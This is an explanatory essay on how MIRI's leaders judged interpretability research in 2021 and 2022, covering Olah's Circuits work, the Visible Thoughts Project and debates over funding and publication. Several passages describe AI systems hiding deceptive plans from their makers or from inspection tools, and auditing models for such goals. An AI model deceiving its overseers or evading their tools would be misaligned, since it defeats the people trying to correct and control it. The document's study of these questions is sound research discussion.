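# MIRI leaders on interpretability in 2021 and 2022: worth funding, unlikely to be enough

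## Who spoke for MIRI, and what was interpretability in 2021?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. In 2021 many people called it transparency. In late 2021 and 2022, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, said that interpretability research deserved all the money it could use well, but that it would probably come too late and would not by itself make a powerful AI safe. Most of these statements came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, then its executive director.

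### MIRI and its leaders

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. A misaligned system may be very good at bringing about something nobody wanted. MIRI (2019) described its goal as understanding how to reliably "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals.

MIRI worried most about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which in these debates means an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Nobody had built one by 2021. Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. MIRI reprinted his estimate at the top of a chat log from September 2021, in which Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests.

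A MIRI blog post under one person's name could be joint work. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained that he endorsed the whole post and had written a decent number of the words, while colleagues had written the rest. He added that bylines on MIRI's blog had meant roughly this for a while. A blog post signed by Soares is therefore close to an official statement, whereas a line in a chat log gives one person's view. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, edited and posted the long exchanges of late 2021, and his index to them, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer in 2020, wrote that year's strategy report. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, reported that he had become chief executive.

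### The research directions of 2017 to 2020

MIRI had lost faith in its main project by the time its leaders judged other people's research. In 2014 it had published a mathematical agenda called Agent Foundations, about how to describe a reasoning system that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI (2017) then announced that it was starting to explore new directions, which became its largest focus for the next few years.

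Soares described three themes in MIRI's research in 2018. The most ambitious was a replacement for gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", with transparency and alignability built in from the start. It also hoped to work out parts of cognition that would be transparent as cognition, and to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computational environment. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. MIRI kept its results private by default, so outsiders had little to evaluate.

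Soares said he wanted "deconfusion" from this work, meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He conceded that the new algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". MIRI and interpretability researchers were in a sense both working on the problem that AI systems are opaque. Interpretability researchers try to understand networks that gradient descent has already produced, while MIRI hoped to build a system that was understandable from the start. According to Soares, an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice.

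At the end of 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress, though with disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. They gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how near he thought AGI might be. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the old lines of research and others turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described this more blandly, as less concrete progress than expected and a search for "new angles of attack".

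This was a well-funded failure by the standards of the field. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and $4.38 million of the support it had received that year came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Nor did the failure improve MIRI's opinion of its rivals. The same strategy report describes the research leadership as still "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals it had seen. (Not everyone at MIRI spent their time that way. Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, wrote a comparison of eleven such proposals in 2020, with the advantages and drawbacks of each.)

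A year later, MIRI still had no new plan. When a guest in the September 2021 chat asked Yudkowsky how he would reallocate researchers if he were dictator, the first reply that came to his mind was "I don't know." In November, Soares wrote in an announcement on behalf of MIRI (2021) that he knew of no plan for a very good future that he believed had "much hope worth speaking of". Their low expectations of interpretability were therefore part of a pessimism about nearly everything, including MIRI's own work. They had no rival method to offer, so it is hard to read their verdict as a preference for one.

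### Why a trained network is hard to read

A programmer can open another programmer's code and find the line with the rule for spotting overdue invoices, but a neural network has no such line. It consists of many small units arranged in layers. In the simplest case, each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is above zero.

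$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here y is the unit's output, the w's are its weights and b is a constant. People choose the arrangement of the layers and the training data. Gradient descent then finds the weights, which encode whatever the network can do. A large network has millions or billions of them.

Anyone who has the model file can print out every weight, so the usual phrase "black box" is a little misleading. But the numbers come without labels, and a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.37 between two units without already knowing what those units respond to. In the September chat, Yudkowsky described this as "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers".

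Chris Olah, the researcher whose work MIRI's leaders singled out, was more hopeful about the same situation. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 talk, he compared a network to a program in which every variable has a sensible name, such as "is_wheel" or "is_dog", but a row of question marks where its definition should be. Reverse engineering the network then takes two steps, which he called "not at all easy". The first is to work out what each unit detects, and the second is to read the weights that connect the units, which only make sense after the first step.

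### Circuits research

Olah's programme was called Circuits. A circuit is a small group of connected units inside a network, together with the weights between them. The programme's founding essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), came out in March 2020, when Olah and his five co-authors were at OpenAI. They observed that most interpretability work tried to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, and proposed to go unit by unit and weight by weight instead, even if that took thousands of hours. They made three claims, all of which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights join these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

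Their best-supported example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In an early layer, they found a family of units that fire when a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels passes through their part of the image. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

It is easy to be wrong about what a unit does, so the researchers checked in several ways. They used a computer to generate images that made a unit fire as strongly as possible, and these images were full of curves. The real photographs that made the unit fire most strongly also contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated such a photograph, the unit gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. They also examined the weights. A curve unit's inputs include cruder curve units from an earlier layer. Those with a matching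 orientation have strong positive weights arranged along the shape of a curve, while those with the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the signal. Lastly, the researchers used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade units behaved much like the trained ones.

That last check is the most impressive because it shows that the explanation was complete enough to build from, at least roughly. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights and could not rule out some rare other cause that makes the units fire.

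Deeper in the same network, Olah and colleagues found a problem that would occupy the field for years. One unit detects cars by firing when there are wheels in the lower part of its window and car windows in the upper part. The next layer has no clean car unit and instead spreads the car signal over a number of units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. But it leaves human readers with units that have several unrelated meanings. Another unit in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

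In 2020, Circuits research had a few convincing results about parts of one image classifier, InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", and they called their evidence that the same features recur in other networks anecdotal. InceptionV1 only classifies images, while the systems MIRI's leaders had in mind would converse and make plans.

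In 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, an AI company that he and other former OpenAI employees founded that year.

### Prosaic alignment and pivotal acts

MIRI's leaders also often wrote about prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with present machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. This is roughly the opposite of what MIRI tried from 2017 to 2020. Interpretability matters to prosaic alignment because, as Soares noted in the November 2021 announcement, many alignment proposals depend on people being able to understand the AI's thoughts, for example to catch early signs of deception.

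MIRI's guide to the late 2021 conversations briefly defines a pivotal act as an action that prevents any future AGI system from destroying the world. The idea is that the first group to build an AGI would still be in danger even if its own system behaved well, because another group might build a dangerous one soon afterwards. Yudkowsky's example in the September chat was an aligned AGI that builds complete molecular-scale machinery for its makers. When he asked in these debates whether a method of alignment was good enough, he usually meant good enough for an AI that can do something on that scale.

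### The texts and the outside participants

The statements come from a small number of texts, which range from typed chat to finished essays.

- Early September 2021: a group chat about AGI, in which Yudkowsky answered questions. MIRI (2021) published the log on 11 November. The guests were anonymous by default, even to Yudkowsky and MIRI. One of them, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gave permission to use his name.
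- 29 November 2021: Soares's announcement of the Visible Thoughts Project, for which MIRI offered prizes to people who would write stories annotated with the author's reasoning.
- September 2021 to March 2022: the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of chat logs and related texts. The chats ran from 5 September to 27 November, and a public question session followed on 2 March 2022, after the last log had come out.
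- June 2022: "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone.
- July and November 2022: posts by Soares on the difficulty of alignment.

MIRI's leaders debated informed opponents in the Conversations. The index to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the main participants from outside MIRI and their employers. Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded, argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute joined that debate. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was the main opponent in the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), which also has comments from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor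 to AI safety work. Christiano, Ngo and Shah also answered questions alongside Soares and Yudkowsky in the March question session, the *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), all in a personal capacity.

None of these lists includes Olah. MIRI's summaries of the logs are about the difficulty of alignment, the speed of AI progress and methods of forecasting, so interpretability was not the main subject of the conversations. Yudkowsky made many of his 2021 comments on Olah's work while answering questions about something else. His best-known comment on it was part of his reply to a guest who asked how he felt about the AI safety community as a whole.

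## What did MIRI's leaders say in favour of funding interpretability, and why?

When the guest asked about the safety community, Yudkowsky began his answer with "Very grim." He thought almost everybody was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless once AI was superintelligent. He then listed a few exceptions, including Olah. He expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late", but said Olah was "exceptional in the field" for trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all".

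Soares was warmer in the November 2021 announcement he wrote for MIRI, where he explained why MIRI was offering prizes for annotated stories when it could have backed research like Olah's. He said MIRI was funding the project because it was a different approach that might also make progress, not because MIRI thought it better or more fruitful. He described the project's task as less ambitious than that of Circuits. In parentheses he added that research in the style of Circuits "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it", and that MIRI had been saying so "for years".

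Both statements are asides, one in a chat reply and the other in a call for writers, and neither includes an argument or a sum of money. In the call for writers, Soares marked his personal opinions with "I (Nate)" but used "we" in the sentence about funding, so he was endorsing funding for Olah's research on MIRI's behalf. Speaking for himself on the same page, he said he did not have much hope in alignment plans that rely on people being able to read an AI's thoughts, and he named Olah's work as a source of such plans.

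### "For years"

Soares cited no earlier statement, so the only evidence that MIRI had been saying this for years is his word. The dates cast a little doubt on the claim, because the founding essay of Circuits was only twenty months old when he made it. Yudkowsky's praise in the September chat was less than three months old and had been public for less than three weeks. Soares may have been counting Olah's transparency work from before Circuits, or advice that he and Yudkowsky gave in private. Such advice would have fit his views, since by 2018 he already regarded opacity as a reason people could not align an AGI. But this only suggests what MIRI's leaders probably thought, and does not show that they told anyone to fund Olah.

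Neither endorsement describes interpretability as scalable, so anyone who summarises MIRI's view with that word is adding to it. In the September chat, an anonymous guest used the word when proposing a different idea, "scalable oversight", in which AI assistants help people check the work of a more powerful AI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not seen any plausible story about how this would produce trustworthy results.

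Soares (2023) came closest to calling interpretability "scalable" in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He called it some of the best research that can be approached "incrementally and by a large number ...". His point was about how many researchers can usefully join in. In machine learning, "scalable" usually means that a method keeps working as networks get bigger, which Soares did not claim there.

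### Why more money would "not obviously help"

Yudkowsky ended the reply in which he praised Olah by saying that everybody would die soon after AGI arrived if alignment research continued at its present rate. He thought extra money "does not obviously help" because it buys only "more low-quality work". Less than three months later, Soares wanted Circuits-style research to have every dollar it could use.

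Yudkowsky was talking about alignment research as a whole, most of which he had just compared to a vast desert, while Soares was talking about one line of research within it. Soares also made it a condition that someone be able to spend the money productively. Funders call the amount an area can use productively its room for funding.

Suppose five people in the world can lead good circuits research, and each can supervise three junior researchers. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, these twenty people can use $5 million, which is the funding Soares's condition covers. If a donor gives $20 million, the other $15 million will go to people who have nobody to guide them and who will write whatever they can publish. Yudkowsky's complaint is about this additional spending.

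The limit can rise, however. If all fifteen juniors learn to lead their own teams, there will be twenty leaders with sixty juniors, and the area can use the whole $20 million. Money for training might therefore be productive even if more money for papers is not. Soares did not say what the limit was or how quickly it might rise, so "all possible dollars" could mean almost any amount.

A MIRI staff member later described a similar general policy in an online discussion after Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin". If an idea seemed to have even "a tiny scrap of hope" and was not already "funding-saturated", MIRI would make sure it got funded, whether the work happened at MIRI or elsewhere. MIRI would make an idea its main focus only if it had a significant amount of hope. Several ideas met the lower standard, but none met the higher one. The staff member did not name the ideas, so it is a guess that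 interpretability was among them. Still, the policy shows how someone can fund research without expecting it to work. The problem was so important, and the world had so little idea of how to solve it, that a small chance of success was worth the money.

MIRI's leaders also thought the field lacked people more than money. Yudkowsky told the September guests that he had a few ideas to try in machine learning, but that they would need a fairly large, closed project full of trustworthy people, which did not seem to exist. One guest replied that this did not sound impossible, since money could buy the computing power and five suitable people could probably be found. In the November announcement, Soares said MIRI itself was limited by its capacity to carry out projects, and he was looking for people who could lead them.

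Several readers of the chat log disagreed with Yudkowsky about money and wondered whether he was being ambitious enough. One proposed offering Terence Tao, often described as the best living mathematician, $5 million to work on AI safety for a year, and others suggested $10 million. The disagreement is about whether a funder can increase the number of leaders in the example above. One commenter doubted that $10 million would have much influence on Tao, but thought that many academics in poorly funded subjects would accept a sabbatical with no strings attached. Another argued that alignment was short of people who could form good models of an unfamiliar domain, not of mathematical skill, and that a career in mathematics selects for something else. A third worried that if dozens of enthusiasts wrote to Tao, he might reasonably conclude that they belonged to a crazy echo chamber.

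Nobody in that discussion had tried the experiment. Yudkowsky had said only that money did not "obviously" help, which does not rule out a less obvious plan that would.

### Why interpretability was an exception

Yudkowsky made other exceptions to his view that nearly all work in the field was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He thought that Paul Christiano's ideas were "all wrong", but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all, and that with ten more like him something might go right. He credited Stuart Armstrong with good work on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI that will let people switch it off. He also mentioned several people who had worked at MIRI, such as Jessica Taylor, who proposed that an AI should choose at random from among its better options instead of always taking the best one.

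Yudkowsky approved of what Christiano and Olah were aiming at but did not expect either of them to succeed. He thought Christiano's ideas were mistaken, while his only objection to Olah's findings was that there would be too few of them and they would come too late. More money may help research that is merely slow, if good people are available to hire, but it can't do much for a wrong idea. That would explain why Soares singled out Circuits for funding, although neither he nor Yudkowsky put it this way.

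Yudkowsky explicitly gave one reason for the exception, which was that Olah's work led towards something important. He did not say there what that was, but other parts of the chat make it fairly clear. He predicted that people would one day face a "completely inscrutable" model that would kill everyone if they made it any more powerful, and that they would have no idea how to read what went on inside it. He said they would need to know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them.

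Olah hoped to answer roughly this kind of question. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a write-up of a conversation with him, he saw four ways interpretability could help, the most important being auditing. Before releasing an AI, its makers would examine it with every tool they had to see what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the goal they intended, they could throw it away and start again. He assumed the AI would not be trying to deceive the tools.

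Yudkowsky also thought that opacity got in the way of other approaches. In the September chat, Steve Omohundro argued for using mathematical proof, with computers that would not run an AI program until they had verified a proof that it would stay within safe limits. He pointed out that checking proofs takes little computation. A 500-line program could rapidly check all of the about 38,000 theorems in MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, and an AI system could already prove 56% of them by itself.

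Yudkowsky did not dispute any of that, but he asked what the theorem would be. Someone might prove that the rounding errors in a network's multiplications stay below a certain size, but those errors are not what makes an AI dangerous. To prove that the AI isn't trying to harm people, you would first have to know which of its numbers have anything to do with people or harm, and nobody did. Omohundro replied that a proof could deal with behaviour instead. To keep a robot butler at home, engineers would formally describe the robot's position and the boundaries of the property, then prove that its program never takes it outside. This seems reasonable for a butler, but it is much harder to see how anyone would draw the boundary for an AI that designs molecular machines or talks to people. Omohundro admitted that he did not yet know how to constrain the use of language.

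A commenter who had been halfway through a doctorate on software verification before joining Anthropic was even more doubtful about proof than Yudkowsky. The commenter offered $1,000 for a far easier proof about a small network that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The challenge was to prove, without running the network, how far its confidence in an answer can shift when a single pixel changes by the smallest possible amount. One reader sketched a strategy that might work.

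Another commenter rejected the premise, pointing out that support vector machines, an older type of learning algorithm, also consist of long lists of numbers, and mathematicians have a good theory of how they work. The commenter thought the bigger gap was in the theory of agents, because nobody had a satisfactory account of what an agent is or what it means for one to be aligned. If that is right, some of the important work does not depend on reading networks, and interpretability is one route among several. MIRI had itself spent years on the theory of agents, so by 2021 Yudkowsky was probably in a worse position than most people to recommend it.

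Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares said in the two endorsements that he liked Circuits because other people can check its findings. That reason is an inference, though some of the work was checked strictly. The handmade curve units in InceptionV1, for instance, were an unusually strict test of an explanation. The inference also fits the worry about low-quality work, because a funder can expand a field more safely if outsiders can tell its good results from its bad ones. Soares came closer to giving this reason in 2023, when he wrote that many people could do interpretability research incrementally. People can only build on one another's results if they can trust them, but he was talking about the size of the workforce.

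Yudkowsky only partly stated the remaining reason, which is that he learned things from Olah's interpretability papers that he could not have predicted. He complained that most alignment research did not teach him anything "I could not have said in advance of the paper being written". He blamed the incentives, saying that people choose projects they know will succeed and lead to a publication, which rules out real research from the start. He never said that Olah's papers had surprised him, so this reason depends on assuming that he judged the work he exempted from his criticism by the same standard as the rest. The assumption is plausible, because nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that a network would store part of its car signal in units that mostly detect dogs.

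In the comments on the log, someone asked Yudkowsky's opinion of an experiment on whether larger models cope better or worse with unfamiliar data. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that neither result would have any clear bearing on alignment. He could think of many experiments that would tell him something new, but he was interested only in those that were also relevant. He was more interested in work by Redwood Research, a young alignment organisation, which was training a language model to avoid violence in stories. That work might help show what the model had actually learned in place of "nonviolence", a question close to the one Olah asked about image classifiers.

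Some readers gave examples supporting his claim that most alignment papers were predictable. One recalled that an organisation called Ought had tested whether groups of people could solve a problem by splitting it into small pieces and working on them separately. The reader had been confident beforehand that the groups would mostly fail unless the problem had a very obvious division, and had heard that this was what happened. Another pointed to a 2018 blog post in which Abram Demski of MIRI described a problem and its solution in about one sentence before moving on to harder ones. DeepMind later ran an experiment that mostly confirmed what Demski had written.

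Rohin Shah disagreed, and he had better evidence than the others because he went through his own papers. He found only two in which he could have predicted, at the start of the project, how his first algorithm would perform. He had meant one of these to communicate an idea and not to discover anything. The other reported some baseline results that he had originally collected for comparison with later, less predictable work, and it became his most cited AI paper. So Yudkowsky's description does not fit at least one prolific researcher. (It is still possible for an experiment to surprise the person who runs it and leave Yudkowsky unmoved, if he considers the question beside the point.)

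One reader also found the standard hard to apply to Yudkowsky's favourites. He had praised Taylor's proposal, an idea for an algorithm, but many of the papers he dismissed also had a new algorithm as their main contribution, and the reader could not see how hers was less predictable. Nobody gave a very good answer. Perhaps Yudkowsky valued a new idea more than the experiments that usually follow it, but then Circuits would be an odd thing for him to like, since it consists mainly of patient observation. His one stated reason, that the work led towards something important, explains why he liked Circuits better than any general rule about surprise does.

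### How readers understood the praise

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, responded to the chat log with a comment that he introduced as a rant. He complained that Yudkowsky, and perhaps MIRI, dismissed everybody else's alignment work, and that people took this seriously despite MIRI's own record of choosing research with a very indirect effect on alignment. He claimed that only Yudkowsky and a few others at MIRI's core thought prosaic alignment impossible, and that they had never given a good argument for that view. He compared them to founders of cancer research who decide that biology can never cure cancer, insist on an extremely abstract mathematical model instead, find it too difficult and then announce that there is no cure.

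Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had not dismissed everyone. When Shimi named research he found promising, Bensinger could show that MIRI already thought well of much of it. Yudkowsky had named Christiano and Armstrong among the exceptions, and MIRI was helping to pay for Armstrong's research and employed Evan Hubinger. Yudkowsky had also liked a post by John Wentworth, another researcher on Shimi's list, so much that he asked Bensinger to promote it in MIRI's newsletter. Bensinger also denied that MIRI despised experiments, but he accepted a weaker version of the charge, that MIRI was "super not into most ML alignment work". He defended the right to say so, arguing that many scientific fields are unhealthy partly because of social pressure not to admit that they are in a bad state.

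Shimi later apologised for the tone and framing of his comment, which he called "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". Richard Ngo had persuaded him that he owed an apology. He did not withdraw the underlying concerns, and said only that other people had expressed them better. (One reader regretted the apology and called it an unhealthy obeisance. This reader thought that Yudkowsky habitually wrote in a way that lowered the standing of people who disagreed with him.)

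Bensinger was right that Yudkowsky had written "almost everybody", not "everybody". But Shimi's reaction is easy to understand. The exceptions were few, several of them had worked for MIRI, and Yudkowsky had publicly told Christiano that his ideas were all wrong. A researcher who was not on the list of exceptions would have found little encouragement in it.

Commenters also disagreed about how far Yudkowsky had endorsed Olah's work. One seemed to treat his remark as a straightforward endorsement. Another answered that it was not "anything like an unconditional endorsement" and that it was compatible with his prediction of too little, too late. The second commenter distinguished between "impossible" and "doomed". A problem is impossible if it has no solution, but a project can be doomed because people are unlikely to finish it before the deadline. On this reading, Yudkowsky could consistently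 think that Olah was taking the right approach and that he would not finish in time.

That interpretation fits the text better, because Yudkowsky put the praise and the prediction next to each other and joined them with "but". It also agrees with what Soares wrote at the end of the month, when he stated a condition about money but did not predict success.

Another commenter tried to make the disagreement between MIRI and its critics more precise, and offered to bet on a prediction. The commenter predicted that a typical person at MIRI would consider almost any experiment less informative about alignment than the commenter did, and would want researchers to spend more time thinking and less time running experiments. But both sides would value a small number of experiments about equally, and MIRI would value some more highly. No one seems to have taken the bet. If the prediction was right,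 the Circuits results were probably among the few experiments that both sides valued about equally, which may be what Yudkowsky's "exceptional" meant in practice.

### Soares's warning of 2023

In spring 2023, Soares wrote that he had long supported interpretability research publicly and still did, but that researchers should not necessarily do all of it in the open indefinitely. Someone who understands how a network works may also see how to make it more powerful. If researchers reached insights that could significantly advance AI, he wanted them to keep those insights private.

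*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, from July 2023, gives a simple explanation of why this might happen. A model that nobody understands is hard to rely on, use or improve, so research that makes models easier to understand for safety purposes also helps everyone else who works with them. By then a growing number of researchers had voiced similar concerns, including Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author, who had asked in April whether people should publish this kind of research at all.

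Yudkowsky had already raised this concern about publication in the September 2021 chat. He compared the time left before AGI to a common resource, which researchers use up whenever they publish results that bring AGI closer. He wanted companies such as DeepMind to let their staff keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotions. Soares applied the same argument to a type of research that MIRI had recommended.

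He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to any insight that would make AI much more powerful, and he thought that the field needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder this. He considered it far more important for people to stop publishing research aimed directly at more capable AI. But if interpretability ever became good enough to matter strategically, he expected it to lead to serious improvements in capability before it saved anyone, and by then the researchers would need to be working in private. In the meantime, he suggested a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems.

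Some replies questioned whether the danger was real. One reader saw no record of interpretability leading to improvements. Another had seen only two papers in which it had improved language models, both from the same laboratory in the previous few months. But the second reader became less confident in this doubt after talking with colleagues. Researchers had mostly improved their models by trying design changes to see what worked, and they would be able to afford fewer such trials as models grew more expensive. They might then turn to interpretability for ideas.

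The best objection to secrecy came from a commenter who thought much of the progress would come from tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with cars and with the free software that most AI researchers rely on. Soares had written as if progress came from insights, which a small group can keep to itself. The commenter imagined the world five years later, and preferred one where AI was six months further ahead but everybody could look inside their models fairly easily, and did, to one where AI was six months behind and nobody had the tools.

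Soares's warning was about publishing, not funding, and he repeated his support for the research in the same post. But the warning affects what counts as money "productively spent". In 2021 the worst outcome Yudkowsky mentioned for a wasted grant was another poor paper. By 2023 Soares thought a very successful grant could also do harm, if the researchers published everything they found.

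## What did MIRI itself pay for?

MIRI funded a different kind of interpretability from Olah's. It set aside $1.2 million for the annotated stories of its Visible Thoughts Project, which it announced in November 2021. That was a large sum for MIRI, which spent about $5.4 million in total in 2022, according to its *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024).

### Stories with the author's thoughts

The stories were text adventures. A player types what a character does, and a narrator, the "dungeon master", describes what happens next. Language models could already play the dungeon master in 2021, with modest success, but nobody could tell how they arrived at their text. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to write out thoughts on the way to its output would make it easier to understand. To get training examples, MIRI asked human authors to play the dungeon master and record their thoughts.

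Suppose the player is Ines, the cook on a merchant ship. In the first step, the author thinks that someone stole the captain's map in the night, that the first mate did it, and that he hid it in the flour barrel. The author also decides that the player should see a clue without yet knowing what it means. The author then writes for the player that the captain has woken everyone to look for the map, and that the first mate is brushing something white off his sleeve. The player types that Ines asks the mate where he was last night. In the second step, the author thinks that the mate will lie, that he doesn't know Ines measures the flour every morning, and that the lie should be one she can catch. The player then reads the mate's claim that he slept soundly and never went near the galley.

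The player never sees the thoughts, which are for the people who run the system. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the story, rather than explanations added afterwards. It asked for about 250 words of thought and about 50 words of story in each step. Authors were to write their reasoning about the fictional world as plain text and their reasoning about the story, such as the decision to plant a clue, in parentheses. Facts to remember, such as the map's hiding place, went in square brackets. Authors could also use braces to mark moments when they noticed they were stuck and had to back up.

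Soares had sensible reasons for choosing stories. He thought English paragraphs were what AI systems produced best in 2021. A fairly introspective person can also explain why the mate should lie, whereas hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face.

### The model and the test of success

MIRI planned to take a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and train it further in two modes. In the first mode, the model reads as much of the recent story as it can take in and predicts the author's next thought. In the second, it reads the same text plus that thought and predicts the next piece of the story. The training is designed to minimize two numbers.

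$$L_{\text{thought}} = -\log p(t \mid h), \qquad L_{\text{story}} = -\log p(s \mid h, t)$$

Here h is the history, t is the thought the author wrote, s is the story text that followed, and p is the probability the model gave to the author's words. Each number is zero if p is 1 and grows as p falls. Once trained, the model would write a thought in the first mode and pass it to the second.

Soares wanted an untrained observer to be able to read the thoughts, predict how the story would develop in the short run, and occasionally explain why something had happened. He also wanted people to be able to change the story by editing the thoughts. For example, if someone edits the thoughts so that the cabin boy took the map, the white dust should turn up on the boy's sleeve. If the mate still brushes his own sleeve, the model is not using the thoughts to write the story. Soares also hoped the stories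 might become more coherent, but that was not the main goal.

One commenter on the announcement soon objected that the model might predict the thoughts and the story by two unrelated mechanisms, so the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it produced the story. Another replied that the order matters, because the text depends on the thoughts if they are written first, and otherwise they are rationalisations.

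The reply is only partly right. The second mode receives both the thought and the history, and training does little to make it use the thought when the history is enough to guess the next sentence. Editing the thoughts is a better check because it directly tests whether they affect the output. A model that passes may still leave things out. For example, the written thoughts might control who stole the map, while something the model never writes down determines whether the thief gets caught.

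Human authors can also invent their reasons afterwards. The two people who wrote MIRI's sample story avoided this by taking turns, so that whoever wrote a thought never wrote the text that followed it. They also noticed at once when a thought was too vague, because the other person had too little to go on. One commenter suggested a further test, in which a second team would make up new thoughts for a finished story without seeing the originals, and judges would try to tell which set was genuine. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would have been cheap and would have shown whether the data contained what MIRI was paying for.

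### The price of a run

MIRI called a complete story with its thoughts a "run" and expected each run to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs it accepted and $1 million for the next hundred.

| | First 10 runs | Next 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Per run | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Per step | $20 | $10 |
| Per word | 6.7 cents | 3.3 cents |

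MIRI guessed that a run would take a skilled author two months, which works out at about 7,000 words every working day. That pace is realistic only if the author can write the thoughts without revising them. MIRI hoped this would be possible, and said the plot did not have to be good enough to publish. An author who writes 2,000 words a day would need about seven months and, at the lower rate, would earn roughly $1,400 a month.

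One commenter thought this was too little to attract skilled writers, because most publications paid 6 to 10 cents a word and writing in such an odd format would not advance anyone's career. Another commenter liked the idea so much that he offered to play the dungeon master for a dollar a step.

MIRI meant the $1 million for someone who could show they were able to organise a hundred runs. That person would pay the writers out of the money and keep the rest. MIRI would also cover expenses in advance for promising applicants and deduct them from any prize. Only Yudkowsky, or someone he appointed, could decide whether a run was good enough.

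The most practical criticism came from a member of EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases language models. Models of the time could read about 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. That is roughly 1,500 words, or five of the thousand steps in each MIRI story. A model would therefore learn little from the stories' length, and would probably learn more from many short, varied ones. Short stories would also be easier to collect, since a thousand people who can write 60 pages are easier to find than a hundred who can write 600, and less work is lost when somebody gives up.

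Someone answering for MIRI said that long stories are easier to write per step, because an author can pick a premise and improvise. For example, a story about a zombie attack on an academy of magic would barely have started after 100 steps. But they said MIRI would gladly accept complete short runs and pay for them in proportion. The critic seemed satisfied and also offered EleutherAI's help in training the models for free. I think the critic was right on the technical point about the models of 2021, although MIRI was openly collecting data for later models too.

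### Why MIRI paid for something it had little hope in

The Visible Thoughts Project would train a model to produce readable text, rather than look inside the network as Circuits did. Soares said that how the model produced this text internally was "left unconstrained". Even if the project had succeeded completely, the network's weights would therefore have been as hard to read as before.

Soares had low hopes for plans that rely on an AI having readable thoughts. These included plans in which people look for signs of deception, and plans in which the AI thinks enough like a person, at least in small steps, for its makers to train it on records of human thought. He mentioned "a variety of reasons" for his doubts but did not list them there.

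He and Yudkowsky still wanted evidence about how far a modern AI could divide its thinking into steps that people can read. In the announcement, they admitted that GPT-3 might be completely unable to use the data and that they might have to wait for a later model. Soares also warned that people who believed in readable thoughts might not accept this experiment as a test of their ideas, and he invited them to suggest changes.

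The other motive was to find the project leaders MIRI lacked. They had to understand the point of one of Yudkowsky's ideas without him constantly correcting them. Someone who found, paid and supervised enough writers for a hundred runs would have shown much of the necessary skill, and Soares said MIRI would probably offer that person a job.

Several readers asked why MIRI did not hire a company that supplies human-written training data, and one was disappointed that nobody had. A supplier might well have produced the stories faster, but MIRI would still have had no one to lead the next project.

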